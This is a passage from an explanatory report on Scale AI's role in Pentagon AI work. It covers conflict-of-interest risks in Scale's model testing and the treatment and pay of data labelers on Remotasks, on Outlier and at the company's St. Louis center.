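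Scale's main business, preparing training data for model developers, creates another problem. Its 2024 announcement named Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic among its customers. Scale must keep its test questions strictly out of the training data it supplies, because even an accidental overlap would raise a model's score without making the model any better. The announcement did not explain how Scale would do this.

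Meta bought its 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, about four months after the one-year testing contract was due to end. The stake can't have influenced the original design of the tests, although Meta was already a customer. It matters more for any comparison of models that Scale makes now. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and that their prototypes became the basis for AI tools on the department's classified networks. If Scale tested those companies' models, it would be evaluating its part-owner's competitors.

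However, Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so Meta cannot use them to direct the company, though it still profits if Scale does well. Scale told Axios that, unlike other suppliers, it was not offering the department a particular language model, and it could lose other developers' trust if it favored Meta's models. The public accounts of the 2024 contract also contain no evidence of a biased test.

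The best protection in the method is that military staff help write and review the model answers, so Scale can't decide alone what counts as a good response. The CDAO also offers buyers common criteria, metrics and standards, which leave a contractor less room to invent its own. Its ordering guide for the 2022 agreement mentions conflict of interest as a reason for a company to turn down a job, but leaves it to the company to raise the issue.

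These measures protect the test's answers better than its design, because someone still has to choose the subjects and decide how much each one counts. Suppose one model scores 95% on summarizing reports and 70% on planning, and a second model scores the reverse. If summarizing counts for 60% of the total and planning for 40%, the first model wins 85% to 80%. If those weights are swapped, the second wins by the same margin. Whoever sets the weights can therefore choose the winner without changing any answers, so the CDAO should set them itself before it sees any results.

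The CDAO could also keep the holdout datasets itself and have a second company repeat Scale's tests. The 2022 agreement includes 78 other companies, and the CDAO can still place orders with them until January 2027.

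## Who does the labeling, and what critics say about their treatment

Before Scale AI worked on Project Maven, some of the people labeling the project's imagery did not know they were helping the military. The Intercept reported in 2019, based on emails it had obtained, that Google had sent Maven images to CrowdFlower in October 2017. CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, split large jobs into small tasks for people who signed up on its website. The workers marked buildings, trees and other objects in wide-area motion imagery, which covers a large stretch of ground in one view, to teach Google's software to tell the objects apart.

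A Figure Eight account executive confirmed the work and said most customers chose to stay anonymous. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers should have the right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial. The article put pay on crowd-work sites as low as $1 an hour, a figure for the industry, not the Maven tasks. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, but The Intercept did not report where the Maven labelers lived.

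Contractors in many countries, including the United States, label data for Scale's commercial customers through two websites, Remotasks and Outlier. Scale says that staff at an office in St. Louis label military imagery. The labor complaints against the company have come from the commercial side.

### Remotasks in the Philippines

*Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in 'digital sweatshops'* (Tan and Cabato, 2023) is a Washington Post investigation of Remotasks in the Philippines, based on interviews with 36 current and former freelancers and on internal messages, payment records and financial statements. All but two of the freelancers said Remotasks had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for finished work. Charisse, 23, spent four hours on a task that should have paid $2 and received 30 cents. Jackie, 26, expected $50 for three days' work and got $12, or $4 a day. The minimum wage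 in the Philippines is $6 to $10 a day, depending on the region. Freelancers said they often earned far less than the minimum, though sometimes more.

Supervisors commonly posted internal messages about late or missing payments, on some projects several times in a month. These messages are better evidence of a wider problem than a group of 36 people, which is not a random sample of the 10,000 or more Filipinos who, according to former employees, worked on the platform.

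Pay also fell over time. Freelancers said they could earn up to $200 a week at first. Rates plunged in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela. A former employee of Scale's Philippine company said pay on some projects dropped from $10 a task to less than one cent. When reviewers rejected a task, the freelancer might have to redo it, accept as little as 2% of the original payment or get nothing. One worker said Remotasks locked him out of his account the day after he complained.

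Scale said on its website that it was "proud to pay rates at a living wage". A spokesperson, Anna Franko, told Tan and Cabato that the pay system was continually improving, that trained specialists reviewed pay disputes and that delays were "exceedingly rare". The supervisors' notices contradict her claim about delays, at least for some projects. Philippine officials said they were alarmed by the findings but unsure how to regulate the platform.

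Fairwork, an Oxford Internet Institute project that scores digital work platforms on labor standards, singled out Scale in 2022 for "obfuscating" its labor process, and in 2023 it gave Remotasks 1 point out of 10. Remotasks failed on several key measures, including whether it paid workers in full. Jonas Valente, an Oxford researcher, objected to terms that let the company withhold payment for work it judged inaccurate, because the vague rules left it free to decide after the work was done. Franko said Scale was disappointed in the assessment and had always designed the work to be flexible, which does not address the complaint about unpaid work.

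### Outlier in the courts and before regulators

Contractors on Scale's Outlier platform write prompts for chatbots, rank the answers and correct mistakes. By August 2024, the US Labor Department was investigating Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and the freelance marketplace Upwork for possible violations of the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. The department dropped the inquiry on 9 May 2025, which does not establish whether Scale broke the law. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* linked the decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement on contract work.

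Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that the company had recruited people with promises of $25–40 an hour, then cut or denied their pay when a task ran over its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleged that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers.

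McKinney's case depended on whether the contractors were really employees, to whom California guarantees a minimum wage, overtime pay and breaks. State law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it does not control the work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. Scale would have had difficulty proving the second, because labeled data is its main product.

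Scale denied liability and settled the claims before trial for $12.5 million. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a post by a law firm that represents employees, reports that the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, so it pays nothing to Remotasks workers in the Philippines. No court ruled on whether the contractors were employees.

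Another wage suit followed in January 2025. That month, other contractors sued over the content of their tasks, alleging that Scale made them immerse themselves in "deeply unsettling, often traumatic scenarios" without mental health support. King & Siegel give no outcome for the suit over task content and describe the settlement as one over wages and hours.

Chloe Agape, who had worked for Scale in New York as a contractor and then as an employee, sued on the day the Labor Department dropped its inquiry. She alleged that the company's time-tracking software left out meetings and phone calls and that she got no meal or rest breaks. The California settlement would not cover her work in New York. Scale told Gazetteer SF that feedback from its contributors was "overwhelmingly positive", that its teams worked to pay and support them fairly, and that it would fight inaccurate claims.

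In October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints over worker surveillance under the European Union's data protection law, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints accuse Outlier of putting advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, making workers repeat facial identity checks and ignoring requests for their own data. The French complaint alleges that one tool logged cursor movements and keyboard input.

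Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, obtains consent and uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). No regulator had ruled by the end of October.

### The St. Louis labelers

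Scale's military labelers work under different conditions. In August 2023 the company advertised for them at $17.25 an hour, on one-year contracts with paid leave and health insurance. The job posting, Scale AI's *Data Labeling Quality Specialist*, required US citizenship, the ability to obtain a Secret security clearance and attendance at the St. Louis office. An eight-hour day at that wage paid $138, roughly 14 to 23 times the daily minimum wage in the Philippines. By June 2024, Scale AI's *Data Labeling Quality Specialist* (2024) offered $18 to $24 an hour and also required the ability to get a Defense Department identity card.

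Scale AI's St. Louis office dates from around the start of the Army contract that probably paid for Maven labeling. In *Scale Announces New Office in Downtown St. Louis* (August 2022), Scale AI promised 215 jobs and named the Army's research laboratory and the JAIC among the customers the staff would work with. In Greater St. Louis, Inc.'s *Scale AI to Open New, State-of-the-Art Center Downtown*, the center's head later spoke of a 250-person team.

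Many of the labelers had no background in AI or satellite imagery. Scale AI says the labelers include former baristas, artists, nurses and military veterans, who learn from experienced imagery analysts. It also says two-thirds of the staff have moved beyond their first job there. The center has also begun training language models to use military terminology. These accounts come from Scale and its local partners, so they are weaker evidence of working conditions than the interviews and payment records from the Philippines, though the job advertisements do show what Scale offered.

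### Whether foreign labor reached Pentagon data

Neither Tan and Cabato nor the reports on the lawsuits describe contractors abroad labeling Pentagon data for Scale. The nearest thing to evidence is Tan and Cabato's remark that Scale had "begun seeking out more contractors in the United States" for sensitive work such as the Pentagon's, which leaves open who had done such work before. noyb named the US government as a Scale customer, citing the 2026 increase in the company's Pentagon agreement, not any military task on Outlier.

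Foreign labor is very unlikely on classified imagery, because anyone who handles it needs a clearance and, with rare exceptions, the government clears only U.S. citizens. But some of Scale's military labeling was probably on unclassified imagery. When the company wrote that it "also" supported classified work, it counted hundreds of labelers in St. Louis and only a little over a hundred staff with clearances. The evidence that the unclassified work stayed in the United States is Scale's own description of the center and the citizenship requirement in the 2023 advertisement.

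The volume of work is consistent with Scale's account. Scale AI's *Scale STL* credits the center with 100 million labels for the Defense Department. If 250 people each worked 2,000 hours a year for four years, they would have had 2 million hours, or 72 seconds per label, and 36 seconds if only half of them were labeling. Either pace is plausible when software makes the first pass, so Scale would not have needed a second workforce elsewhere. In May 2026, Harris again named St. Louis as the source of the labeled data sold under the Pentagon agreement.

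The military may still benefit indirectly from the commercial contractors' work. noyb lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic among Scale's customers, and all four signed agreements with the Pentagon in mid-2025. If Outlier contractors ranked answers that helped train those companies' models, military staff now use the results of that work, even though the contractors never saw military data.

### What the criticism means for the defense contracts

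The ethical objection applies whoever labeled the Pentagon's data, because public money supports a company that, according to its commercial workers, has failed to pay them properly. One answer is that the Pentagon pays for different workers, who earn hourly wages, and that canceling their work would not raise anyone's pay in the Philippines. This is a good reply to the charge that military labels come from sweatshops, but a weaker one to the objection to funding the company at all, especially since Wang cited the St. Louis jobs when he asked Congress to invest in an AI workforce. The Pentagon could ask bidders to disclose how they pay all their labelers, including those on commercial projects. That would address the objection better than dropping Scale, because even without Scale the department would still be using language models from Outlier's customers.

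The complaint about Figure Eight applies much less to the labelers in St. Louis. People who apply for a security clearance to label imagery know they will be working for the government and can turn the job down.

Critics could also raise the security concern that a company with so many remote workers may not know who they are. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work and an advertisement illustrated with an Outlier dashboard. A buyer can work under another person's name. Outlier's repeated identity checks make that harder, but noyb wants regulators to investigate those checks, among other practices.

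The St. Louis center largely avoids this problem, since its labelers work on site and pass background checks. Scale has also recruited security staff for St. Louis and Washington, according to Scale AI's *Industrial Security Specialist*. The remaining risk would come from any systems or managers the two workforces share, and Scale has published little about them.

Bad working conditions can also lower the quality of labels. Contractors have a reason to hurry if they lose pay when a task runs over time, and little reason to be careful if they expect no pay. Hourly wages in St. Louis remove much of that pressure, although Scale's bid for the Sequoia contract still set speed targets. The NGA rejected that bid partly over its low accuracy standard for the first pass, but that criticism concerned Scale's process, not the labelers' pay or treatment.

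Enabled Intelligence, which won Sequoia, specializes in labeling for classified systems, according to Breaking Defense. Observer described it as a startup that hires neurodivergent workers, a term that includes autistic people and people with ADHD. Employers who recruit them for such work often cite their attention to detail and skill at spotting patterns, abilities that Scale says it also values in St. Louis. The NGA compared the companies' methods, so its decision does not show that either company's workers are better at labeling.

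The hiring policy also does not show that Enabled Intelligence treats its labelers better. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, discussed the labeled footage the company sells in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*, but the article does not cover the labelers' pay or contracts. Scale's advertisements do cover these for St. Louis.
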